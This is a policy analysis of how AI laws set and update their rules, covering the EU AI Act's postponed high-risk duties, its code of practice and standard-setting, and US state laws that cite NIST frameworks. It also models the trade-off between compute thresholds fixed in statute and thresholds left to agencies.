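In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on missing standards and guidance and on member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. They asked the Commission to have support ready in time, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". They did not explain what was wrong with the Commission's version, but they probably objected that companies would struggle to plan products around a date that depended on a future decision, and that "adequate" was vague enough to argue about in court. The Commission could also have put off the decision under pressure from industry, or called thin guidance adequate because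 it was in a hurry.

One advantage of the proposal was that the Commission could have brought the rules forward but could not have postponed them beyond the final dates. If the standards had been ready by January 2027, the rules for hiring software could have applied from July instead of December. Parliament and the Council gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for certainty. Given the state of the standards in late 2026, they probably gave up little, because the Commission would have had to decide before June 2027 to bring forward the rules for hiring software.

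The fixed dates also put pressure on the standards bodies and the Commission, because companies will complain if the rules arrive without standards. But the legislators moved the old dates, which were also fixed. The Council and Parliament adopted their negotiating positions in March 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply and just over eight months after the Commission's proposal.

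Legislators can therefore quickly change a date fixed in law when companies face an imminent cost. They did not change the compute threshold, which had no such deadline. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will ask for another postponement and can cite the first as a precedent.

The delay will also have some effects after 2027, because the new law applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. If the seller launches its hiring software in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling the software without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change significantly.

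In *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian opinion piece published in Digi.no before the amendment passed, a member of JTC 21 urged companies to keep preparing. The member argued that the standards would make compliance clearer but not easier, and that they could not fix a system already built irresponsibly. The member added that standards may be the wrong starting point for many smaller companies, since the Act does not require certification.

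The amendment also gives the standards bodies more work. The Commission must ask them, without undue delay, for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's request to the standards bodies covers high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act lets a company use a code of practice to show that it meets its obligations until a harmonised standard exists.

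Independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission published it in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline but much sooner than the first standard. One chapter covers documentation and another covers copyright. The third, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk. It names four risks that companies must always assess:

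- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The code partly specifies which capabilities count as dangerous, but each company still defines the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable and explains its choice to the Commission. This is stricter than California's SB 53, because the Commission can question the company's framework and evaluate the model itself, but it is still far from a common set of tests.

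Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. Signing also gives weaker protection than following a harmonised standard, because codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", as the European Parliament and Council noted in the 2026 amendment.

The amendment simplified the procedure on the ground that codes have this limited legal effect. Previously, the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that member states usually vote on in committee. Now it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. This makes a revised code easier to adopt, for example if researchers find a better test for a dangerous ability, but it also removes a check on the Commission if it wants to accept a weaker code.

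### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Legislators do not vote on harmonised standards, though they can veto a delegated act on the compute threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public. The group had already asked the Commission for some of this information, and the Commission had replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

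That answer is awkward because the Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as more than private documents since 2016. In James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone containing pyrite, which had cracked a building in Dublin. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. It relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting and monitoring standards and publishing their references.

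The second ruling concerned access to the text of standards. Standards bodies usually sell their standards and claim copyright in them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against it. The Court held that these standards were part of EU law and that people had to be able to find out what the law required of them, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards.

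Both cases involved standards with published references. Corporate Europe Observatory wants openness to extend to the drafting, when outsiders can still influence the text. The Commission answered that its final review gives it proper control over the outcome, and that it cannot dictate the technical content of work that is private, "market driven and consensus-based". Seven Commission officials follow the committee, and the standards bodies must report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. Parliament or a member state can object to a published standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

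According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. This does not show that consumer groups have equal weight, and outsiders cannot judge how balanced the committee is without the experts' affiliations.

The best argument for leaving technical details to standards committees is their expertise. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, but writing them requires people who build and test AI systems, many of whom work for the companies the Act regulates. Legislators would struggle to write an accuracy test for hiring software, let alone one for each high-risk use. The argument that committees are faster is much weaker on the evidence so far. A committee can in principle revise a standard without waiting for legislators, but the first AI standard took longer to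 produce than many statutes.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing participants' affiliations and meeting minutes would add little to the drafting time and would let the public see who chose a test or a measure of accuracy. It would not by itself give consumer groups the staff to match large companies in dozens of drafting projects.

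## US state laws that point to the federal AI risk framework

The EU gives a private standard legal effect only after the Commission has checked the specific edition and published its reference. Some US states have tried a simpler method. Their statutes name an existing document, usually the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and give legal protection to companies that follow it. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance.

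NIST published version 1.0 of the framework for voluntary use in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The summary in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists the qualities of trustworthy AI that the framework describes, such as safety, security and fairness, and its four functions for managing risk: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework sets no compute threshold and no pass mark for any test. A state law that cites it refers to a procedure that companies can follow in many ways.

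### One edition or the latest

Federal agencies may use only static references in their regulations. Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits each incorporation by reference to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, and excludes later revisions. The agency must identify the document by title, date and edition, summarise it, and explain how people can obtain it.

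Part 51 does not bind Congress or state legislatures. They can write "the latest version" into a statute if their constitutions allow it, but they would then be adopting text that does not exist yet. State courts may object to this under the nondelegation doctrine, which many of them apply more strictly than the US Supreme Court does.

A Pennsylvania case shows how a law that relies on an outside document can fail in court. A 1996 state law moved injured workers onto benefits that end after 500 weeks if a doctor rated their impairment below 50 percent. Doctors had to use "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. The guide was in its fourth edition when the law passed, but the doctor who rated Mary Ann Protz used the sixth and put her impairment at 10 percent. In 2017 the state's supreme court struck the provision down because the legislature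 had given the association no policy to follow and no limits on how it could change the formula. The legislature replaced the provision in 2018 with one that names the sixth edition, so later editions apply only if legislators adopt them.

California's courts have been more permissive. In 1968 the state supreme court upheld a proposed ordinance in the city of Alhambra that would have paid its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Nobody in Alhambra could know what Los Angeles would pay in later years, but the court reasoned that Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay. On this view, a dynamic reference is acceptable if the outside body has its own interest in setting a sound standard.

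Delegation to a private group raises a further concern, since the group may profit from its own decisions. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that collected money from cotton farmers to eradicate the boll weevil, an insect pest. Under the court's test, judges consider, among other things, whether a state body can review the group's decisions, whether the group has a financial interest in them, and whether the legislature gave it standards to apply. NIST is a federal agency, so citing its framework raises this concern less than citing a standard from a private body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

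### Colorado's reference, which never took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that used such a system could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The act measured the programme against the "latest version" of the framework, which made the reference dynamic. It also accepted the ISO/IEC 42001 standard or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, and let the state's attorney general designate other frameworks.

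Nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's act. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start by five months. In April 2026 xAI sued, arguing that the act violated free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, according to the National Law Review. xAI did not argue that the act unlawfully delegated legislative power, so no court has considered whether the words "latest version" were lawful. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement to suspend enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the act.

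The new act drops the duties to run a risk management programme and carry out yearly impact assessments, as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) explain in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. The state therefore no longer needed an outside framework to judge these programmes. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the attorney general to write rules on these duties by 1 January 2027. Colorado has thus replaced a dynamic reference with delegation to a state official.

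The new act still contains a dynamic reference to a federal rule. It exempts some technology that companies use to comply with financial crime laws, including the Federal Trade Commission's identity-theft rule "as amended". The more natural reading of those words includes later amendments, so the agency could change the exemption slightly without a vote in Colorado. A court could instead read them as covering only amendments made before May 2026.

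### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits building or deploying AI systems for certain purposes, such as unlawful discrimination. It gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a supplement to its main framework.

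Following the profile is therefore not enough. Suppose a lender's internal review finds that a manager set up its chatbot to turn away applicants of one religion. The lender has a defence if it substantially complies with the profile, but it does not have this defence if the attorney general's investigators find the problem first.

The reference is dynamic, but a company can choose not to rely on it, so a challenge like the one in Pennsylvania is less likely to succeed. A Texas court worried about delegation could also uphold the clause by reading "most recent" as the most recent version when the legislature voted in 2025, which would make the reference static.

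### California's references to standards

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its safety framework. The Act, as reproduced by AGORA, does not name any specific document or edition. A developer could probably satisfy this clause by explaining that it follows no such standards or practices.

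But the developer must also comply with its own published framework. A developer that writes that it will follow version 1.0 of NIST's framework is bound to that version, while one that writes "the current version" must follow each new version NIST publishes. California has left companies to choose between a static and a dynamic reference.

The Act handles federal rules on incident reporting more carefully. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and failing to do so violates California law. If the document stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

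This makes California's own rule a minimum. For example, the office might designate a federal rule that requires reports within 15 days, the same as California's general deadline. If a later administration extended the federal deadline to 60 days, the office would have to revoke its designation, and developers would return to California's 15-day rule. But the Act sets no deadline for the revocation, and developers can rely on the weaker federal rule until it happens.

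So far the office has little to designate. In October 2026 NIST and two other federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary. The Act allows the office to designate guidance, but the office would probably have trouble finding that a recommendation to report is equivalent to a legal deadline.

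| Law | What it refers to | Edition | Effect of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | "latest version" of NIST's (dynamic) | Helps to show reasonable care; never took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 | Federal identity-theft rule | "as amended" (probably dynamic) | Exempts some compliance technology |
| Texas, 2025 | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | "most recent version" (dynamic) | Defence for a violation the company finds in its own review |
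| SB 53, safety frameworks | National and international standards | None named; the developer chooses | None, unless the developer promises to follow the standard |
| SB 53, incident reports | Federal rules that a state office designates | Depends on the designation, which the office must revoke if the rule becomes too weak | Replaces California's reporting rules |

### The instruction to revise the framework

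Dynamic references are appealing because experts can keep the law current without changes to the statute, but this depends on the experts working free of political interference. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", and climate change from the framework. Because the framework is not a regulation, NIST can change it without notice and comment, and the changes are hard to challenge in court.

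NIST has not yet carried out the instruction. In August 2026 its online copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress, and none appears to have come out by early November. The "latest version" of the main framework is therefore still the one from January 2023, and the Action Plan has not changed any company's duties under state law.

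The effect of a revision would depend on how broadly NIST reads its instructions. A narrow reading would remove little more than one of the six categories under the "govern" function, the one that asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce. A broader reading might also remove the material on harmful bias. Colorado's 2024 act was mainly about discrimination, so under the broader reading the state would have been judging companies partly by a framework that no longer dealt with the subject. The act allowed the attorney general to designate additional frameworks but not to remove NIST's.

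The effect in Texas would be smaller, because the state's act covers only intentional discrimination and the profile matters only to the defence. The instruction may not apply to the profile, although the profile discusses misinformation at greater length than the main framework does. If NIST shortened the profile, companies could use the defence with slightly less work.

Renaming the profile could also cause confusion, because the Texas act cites it by its title, which begins with "Artificial Intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. If NIST changed the title, a court would probably treat the new document as the next version of the profile, but the attorney general could argue otherwise.

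The dynamic references have so far not kept either state's law especially current. The main framework predates GPT-4, and NIST had not finished revising it more than a year after the Action Plan. The references would also not have protected the states from a change in federal policy. A static reference to version 1.0 would have done so, but it would have become outdated. The mechanism in SB 53 is better than either because it lets a state accept a federal update that is at least as strict and requires it to reject one that is not. However, it is easier to apply to a reporting deadline than to a risk framework. Officials can compare 15 days with 60, but they would struggle to decide which of two editions of a document is stricter when the document sets no measurable requirements.

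### Who may read a standard that has become law

NIST's documents are free, but ISO sells its standards, including the one Colorado named, so a company might have had to buy a copy to learn what would count as reasonable care. Part 51 requires a federal agency to use only documents that are reasonably available, but they need not be free.

In ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org, three US standards publishers sued Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that later won access to the EU's toy safety standards. It had posted hundreds of the publishers' standards online after federal agencies incorporated them into regulations. In September 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that posting incorporated standards free of charge, for non-commercial purposes, was fair use, an exception to copyright. The judges saw little evidence that the publishers had lost sales. They did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright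 when it becomes law.

This was partly because the publishers had since updated all the standards at issue in the appeal, while regulators were slower to update their static references, and engineers tend to buy the current edition. Under a dynamic reference, the current edition would be the law, so free posting could cost a publisher much more. A private body may therefore welcome a static reference but resist a dynamic one. The case also concerned federal regulations, and a court might reach a different result where a state statute offers a standard only as one route to a defence.

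### Private verifiers and auditors in California

California's two laws of September 2026 rely on private organisations more than on private documents. An early draft of SB 813, from March 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General approve such organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers a defence to liability if they were sued over harm from a certified model. By May the draft had reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under both drafts, private bodies paid by developers would have influenced the outcome of injured people's lawsuits.

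The bill's author removed the presumption in January 2026. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the June draft proposed a state commission to write standards for auditors. Later amendments dropped the commission too. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a Senate vote of 31 to 7 for the January version and no votes against the final one, which suggests that the changes removed most of the opposition.

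As enacted, the law requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant may propose the benchmarks and methods it will use, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and industry standards change. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it can suspend or end a designation. A verifier may charge the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

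A verifier's work now has little legal effect. No company has to hire one, and nobody is liable merely for failing to meet a standard identified under the law. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The judge or jury decides how much weight it deserves, which largely answers the objection that the state has handed public power to private firms. The limited legal effect also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

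AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must not take a job with a client while auditing it, and must have no interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Each must also file a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST, according to Mondaq. As under SB 53, whoever writes the document in practice decides which edition of a standard to use.

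Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had auditors assess whether the AI system itself met minimum safety and reliability requirements. The enacted definition suits SB 53, under which the main legal question is whether a developer has kept its own promises, but a company with a weak safety framework could pass such an audit.

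The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 already partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements if they also meet its own.

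In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Newsom brought the deadline for the verifiers' criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and asked for recommendations on whether verifiers should check frontier developers' safety frameworks and work inside their laboratories. If California made such checks compulsory, a verifier's choice of benchmarks could determine whether a developer complied with the law, which would again raise the question of how much power a state may give a private body.

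## Weighing an outdated number against a reversed one

A compute threshold written into a statute may become outdated before the legislature changes it, while one set by an agency may be reversed after the next election. Political scientists have studied the choice between legislating and delegating since the 1980s, mainly to explain legislators' decisions. Their theories also help predict which risk is greater in a given legislature.

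### Why legislators fix a detail or give it away

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that whoever controls the government today knows that opponents may control it tomorrow. People who expect to lose power therefore constrain their successors, for example with detailed statutes, even if this makes their own programmes less effective. Opponents also have a say in the design and press for structures that will hamper the agency.

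California fits only part of this theory. When SB 53 passed, Democrats had held the governorship since 2011 and both houses for longer, so they had little reason to fear a hostile successor. They still fixed the 10^26 threshold in statute and dropped the Attorney General's power to revise it. Moe's point about opponents fits better, because the legislature made that change in amendments meant to satisfy the bill's critics. The committee did not record who asked for it, however.

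Fear of losing power better explains how departing officials behave. In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou found that US political appointees hand more authority to civil servants who share their views, especially in the last months before the other party takes over.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators can delegate and still steer the agency through its procedures. A statute can make an agency announce its plans, hear from certain groups and consider certain evidence. Legislators then learn of an unwelcome decision early enough to fight it, and the groups they care about have an advantage in the proceedings. Procedures can also slow agency decisions. Their 1999 article, *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, describes the main US law on agency procedure as a first step towards rules that favour the status quo. Such rules would delay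 both updates to a threshold and reversals of it.

Congress tried to influence export limits through the 1998 export act, which required the president to report and wait before raising one. His August 2000 report left out most of the known military uses, but he raised the limit anyway. The companies most affected wanted the higher limit, so nobody had much reason to go to court. These requirements gave Congress information and time but did little to change the president's decision.

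Wiseman and Wright (2018) argue that two Supreme Court rulings weakened procedures as a means of control in general. One was Chevron, which the Court has since overruled. In the other, the 1983 State Farm case, the Court stopped the Reagan administration from scrapping a car safety rule without adequate reasons. State Farm still applies and gives some protection to a threshold that an agency has set by regulation, but it would not have protected the 10^26 figure in President Biden's executive order.

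### Gridlock as a reason to delegate

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2014) explains why legislators who cannot agree on a policy may still agree to delegate it to an agency. Suppose a law needs the votes of two legislators, one who wants it to cover many AI models and one who wants it to cover few. If the current threshold lies between their positions, they won't agree to change it, because any change makes one of them worse off.

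As the technology changes, cheaper computing might bring hundreds more models under the law, or better training methods might leave the most capable ones outside it. Both legislators dislike this uncertainty and would gain from a promise to correct the threshold either way. But neither can trust the promise, because whoever likes the new outcome will refuse to vote for the correction. An agency that can act without their votes will correct the threshold.

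Callander and Krehbiel calculate which agencies both legislators would accept. Place outcomes on a line, with one legislator's ideal at *l*, the other's at *r*, and the present law at *s* between them. Technology will shift the outcome by *γ* to the left or right with equal chance. The legislator on the left will accept an agency whose own ideal is no further right than

*l* + √((*s* − *l*)² + *γ*²/2)

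and the legislator on the right has a matching limit. With *l* = 0, *r* = 2, *s* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0.5, they would both accept any agency with an ideal between about 1.39 and 1.54. If technology never changed, *γ* would be zero and they would never delegate. Afterwards, the same disagreement that stopped them from changing the law stops them from taking the power back, so the agency can rely on keeping it.

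The EU AI Act supports the first half of this argument. Parliament and a large majority of member states, which had to approve the Act, expected the 10^25 threshold to go out of date and gave the Commission power to amend it. The second half has not worked so far. The model assumes that the agency makes the correction, but more than two years after receiving the power, the Commission had not used it.

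The agency's goal in the model also stays fixed, so the model leaves out reversal, which is fairly easy to add. Suppose an election moves the agency's ideal by *σ* to the left or right, again with equal chance. The *γ*² in the formula then becomes *γ*² − *σ*². If *σ* is larger than *γ*, no agency is acceptable to both legislators, so delegation is attractive only while legislators expect technology to move the outcome further than elections will.

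Moe would probably object that some people benefit when a law goes out of date. His *Power and Political Institutions* criticises theories that treat institutions mainly as voluntary cooperation and neglect power. A company whose best model falls just below a threshold has no reason to want the threshold corrected, and may lobby against giving anyone the power to correct it.

### Rules that stop serving their purpose

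*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, explains that lawmakers often cannot write down exactly what they want to control, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure. Such a rule becomes "misspecified" when the proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose.

Congress's 180-day email rule, for example, used a message's age as a proxy for whether its owner had abandoned it, but age stopped being a good proxy once storage became cheap. The article recommends using fewer proxies, stating the purpose in the law, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. Most of these steps would have helped with email, but a statement of purpose alone would probably not have been enough, because a court cannot easily read "180 days" to mean something else.

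Courts may be just as strict about definitions. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the music industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from a computer, a federal appeals court found that the Act did not cover the device. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". A legislature that writes a definition into a statute should expect judges to apply it even after it has stopped making sense.

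### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how the two risks compare. The probabilities are assumptions, chosen for illustration.

Suppose a law runs for eight years and its threshold needs revising after year 2. If the number is in the statute, the legislature amends it with chance *a* in each later year, and every year until it does so is lost. The expected loss in years is

(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + … + (1 − *a*)⁶

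A number set by an agency stays current, but a new government takes office after year 4 and abandons it with probability *h*. Abandoning it loses the last four years, so the expected loss is 4*h* years, or 2 years at *h* = 0.5.

The statute loses about 4.2 years if the legislature has a 10% chance of acting each year (*a* = 0.1), and about 1 year if the chance is 50% (*a* = 0.5). Hard-coding is better than leaving the number to an agency only if that chance is above about 31%. At *a* = 0.1, the statute does slightly worse than an agency whose number is certain to be abandoned, which would lose 4 years.

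A third option is to put a number in the statute and let an agency update it. If a new government withdraws the agency's number, the old statutory number applies again, and the legislature can start trying to amend it in year 5.

| Chance that the legislature amends in a given year | Years lost, number fixed in statute | Years lost, agency sets the number | Years lost, statutory number that an agency can update |
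|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The combined design loses the fewest years in every row, but only because the new government withdraws the agency's number. If the government instead replaced that number with 10^30 operations, the statutory figure would not return and the loss would again be 2 years.

Realistic values of *a* for Congress may be very low. Congress took 38 years to amend the Delaney Clause and has never changed the 180-day rule or the acid rain cap. A chance of 0.03 a year, or about one amendment every 33 years, would lose 5.4 of the 6 years. But these laws are well known because they went out of date, so they make Congress look slower than it usually is. As for *h*, three of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024 replaced a Democrat with a Republican. If each of those changes had ended a safety rule,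 *h* would be about 0.43. Many rules survive such changes, so the true figure is probably lower, and lower for a published regulation than for an executive order.

The model also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Slow agencies.** If the agency took two years to make its first revision, it would lose years 3 and 4 as well, for a total of 4 years at *h* = 0.5. That is almost as bad as the statute at *a* = 0.1.
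- **Partial failure.** An outdated threshold may still cover many of the right models, while an abandoned one covers none. If an outdated year did only half as much harm, the statute's 4.2 lost years would count as 2.1, about the same as the agency's 2.
- **Second reversals.** A later government can bring a number back, as the Biden administration did with the light bulb standard.
- **Costs to companies.** The model counts years of lost coverage and ignores what companies spend to comply with a threshold that covers too much, or to prepare for one that keeps moving.

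### How stable the statutes have been

The model assumes that legislatures do not reverse statutes. Recent changes to AI laws make this doubtful. The EU amended its AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, and New York and Colorado each replaced an AI act before it had taken effect. In all three cases the legislature delayed or removed duties that companies were about to face.

A legislature can repeal a number fixed in statute, but it can also repeal the law that gives an agency its power. If the legislature had a one-in-four chance of repealing either law after year 4, the break-even point in the model would move from about 0.31 to about 0.36. Hard-coding would still protect against a new president or governor acting alone, but its advantage would be smaller.

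The quick amendments do not show that legislatures will keep thresholds current. The EU did not change its compute threshold, New York kept 10^26 while dropping its clause on distilled models, and Colorado's act had no compute threshold. New York's new text also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. Supporters of a law may reasonably avoid asking for a better threshold if the amending bill could also weaken the rest of the law.

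Whether a legislature corrects a flawed rule seems to depend heavily on whether the rule is too strict or too lenient. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, with a definition so broad that it covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower one. Congress amended the Delaney Clause four years after a court enforced it in full against pesticides. Companies had good reason to demand change in both cases. The email rule and the acid rain cap protected people too little, and Congress left both as they were. The chance of amendment *a* is therefore probably much higher for a threshold that covers too many models than for one that misses dangerous ones.

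The risk that a number will become outdated or be reversed also depends on the legislature. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing as McNollgast, argue in *The Political Economy of Law* that each additional person or body able to block a law makes a government better at keeping its commitments and worse at changing policy. Many can block a federal bill in the US, including congressional committees, party leaders, either chamber and the president, through the veto. A number in a federal statute is therefore less likely to be reversed than one in New York's law, but more likely to become outdated.

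### Comparing the designs

| Design | Example | If the number is outdated | If a later government is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with official recommendations | California's SB 53 | The legislature must pass a new act | It must pass a new act |
| Fixed, with a power to update | SB 53's July 2025 draft | An official can change it | The official can loosen it |
| Updates within limits | FRONTIER Act | An official can change it in the permitted direction | The official can loosen it if the limits allow |
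| Legislative veto | EU delegated acts | An update takes a few months longer | Legislators can block a looser number |
| Sunset | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Legislators must return to it by a set date | The programme lapses if they do nothing |
| Relative definition | The EU's "high-impact capabilities" | The definition moves with the best models | It must amend the law |
| Company spending | FRONTIER Act's larger-developer tiers | It matters less which model is dangerous | Depends on who can change the dollar figure |

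Recommendations give legislators a ready-made proposal, which may slightly raise the chance of an amendment. But legislatures have limited time for debate, and a report does not oblige them to schedule a vote. A stronger version would require each house to vote on the recommendation within a set period, although a house can usually waive its own rules.

**A power to update** does well in the model if the agency uses it. Besides the fear of overreach, Arnold and Bernardo list two objections to such a power: sudden changes make it hard for companies to plan, and a state agency may lack the expertise. They recommend predictable reviews and a named official with enough staff and data. These measures mainly address an agency that overreaches or acts badly. A legislature could guard against an agency that does nothing by adding a deadline and a backstop, as Congress did for light bulbs.

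Limits on an agency's updates can guard against reversal as well as overreach. Arnold and Bernardo suggest telling the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". A matching instruction could forbid the regulator to raise the threshold so that a model is no longer covered, unless it had made that finding about the model. The FRONTIER Act has a broader criterion of this kind, but its firm limit is that officials may raise the threshold and may not lower it. Companies will press Congress for increases anyway, while Congress is unlikely to lower the threshold on its own, and any decrease would still need an act. Similarly, in Callander and Krehbiel's model, when legislators can delegate within limits, those who control the agenda set the limits to their own advantage, and outcomes are less stable than under full delegation.

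It would be safer to let officials raise or lower the threshold but make raising it harder, for example with a longer waiting period. A rule that allowed only stricter thresholds would make every reduction permanent.

In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act. Congress once gave itself a similar power by writing laws that let one house overturn an agency's decision, but the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in INS v. Chadha in 1983. Congress now has to pass a law to stop a new number, as under the 1998 export act, and the president can veto that law. Even the EU's veto only helps when legislators disagree with the officials.

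**A sunset** makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces legislators to look at the number again, but if they fail to agree, the law ends instead of continuing as it normally would. McNollgast point out that this gives much more power to whoever controls the agenda, since they can offer a weak renewal and leave the others to accept it or get nothing. Opponents of an AI law could end it just by delaying renewal. A legislature could avoid most of this by letting only the number expire and replacing it with a written description of the covered models, while the duties continue. Companies near the line would then face some uncertainty until legislators or officials agreed on a new figure.

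#### Definitions relative to the best models

A statute can define its target by comparison, as the EU does, or by formula. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far, so Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations would put it at 5 × 10^25. Officials would still have to establish the size of the largest run, but they would have much less discretion than if they chose the threshold themselves. A hostile government could misreport that size, but a court could check it more easily than a policy judgement.

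If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the formula would raise the threshold tenfold to 5 × 10^26, and the law would stop covering nearly all competitors' models, though they would be just as dangerous as before. Any relative definition has this problem because it follows the frontier, and a capability that was exceptional in 2025 may still help someone build a weapon in 2030. Relative definitions suit a law meant to give the government early knowledge of new risks, but a fixed definition is better for a law meant to control a known danger.

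#### Triggers based on company spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of large models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. US law regulates many banks and insurers according to the firm's characteristics because financial products change quickly, but it regulates drugs one product at a time because a drug changes little once on the market. They see AI as more like finance.

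One argument against compute thresholds is that updating the number cannot fix them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics in 2024, yet was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047. An agency that lowered the threshold to reach such models would also cover many weak ones. It would also need to keep deciding what counts as training compute, such as whether to include repeated work when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a covered model discovered a more efficient design, the agency would have to decide whether a small model built on that design is covered too. States could answer these questions differently.

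A company-wide trigger also covers risks that are not specific to one model, such as theft of a training method or sabotage by an employee. It removes the need to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report on all its systems at regular intervals.

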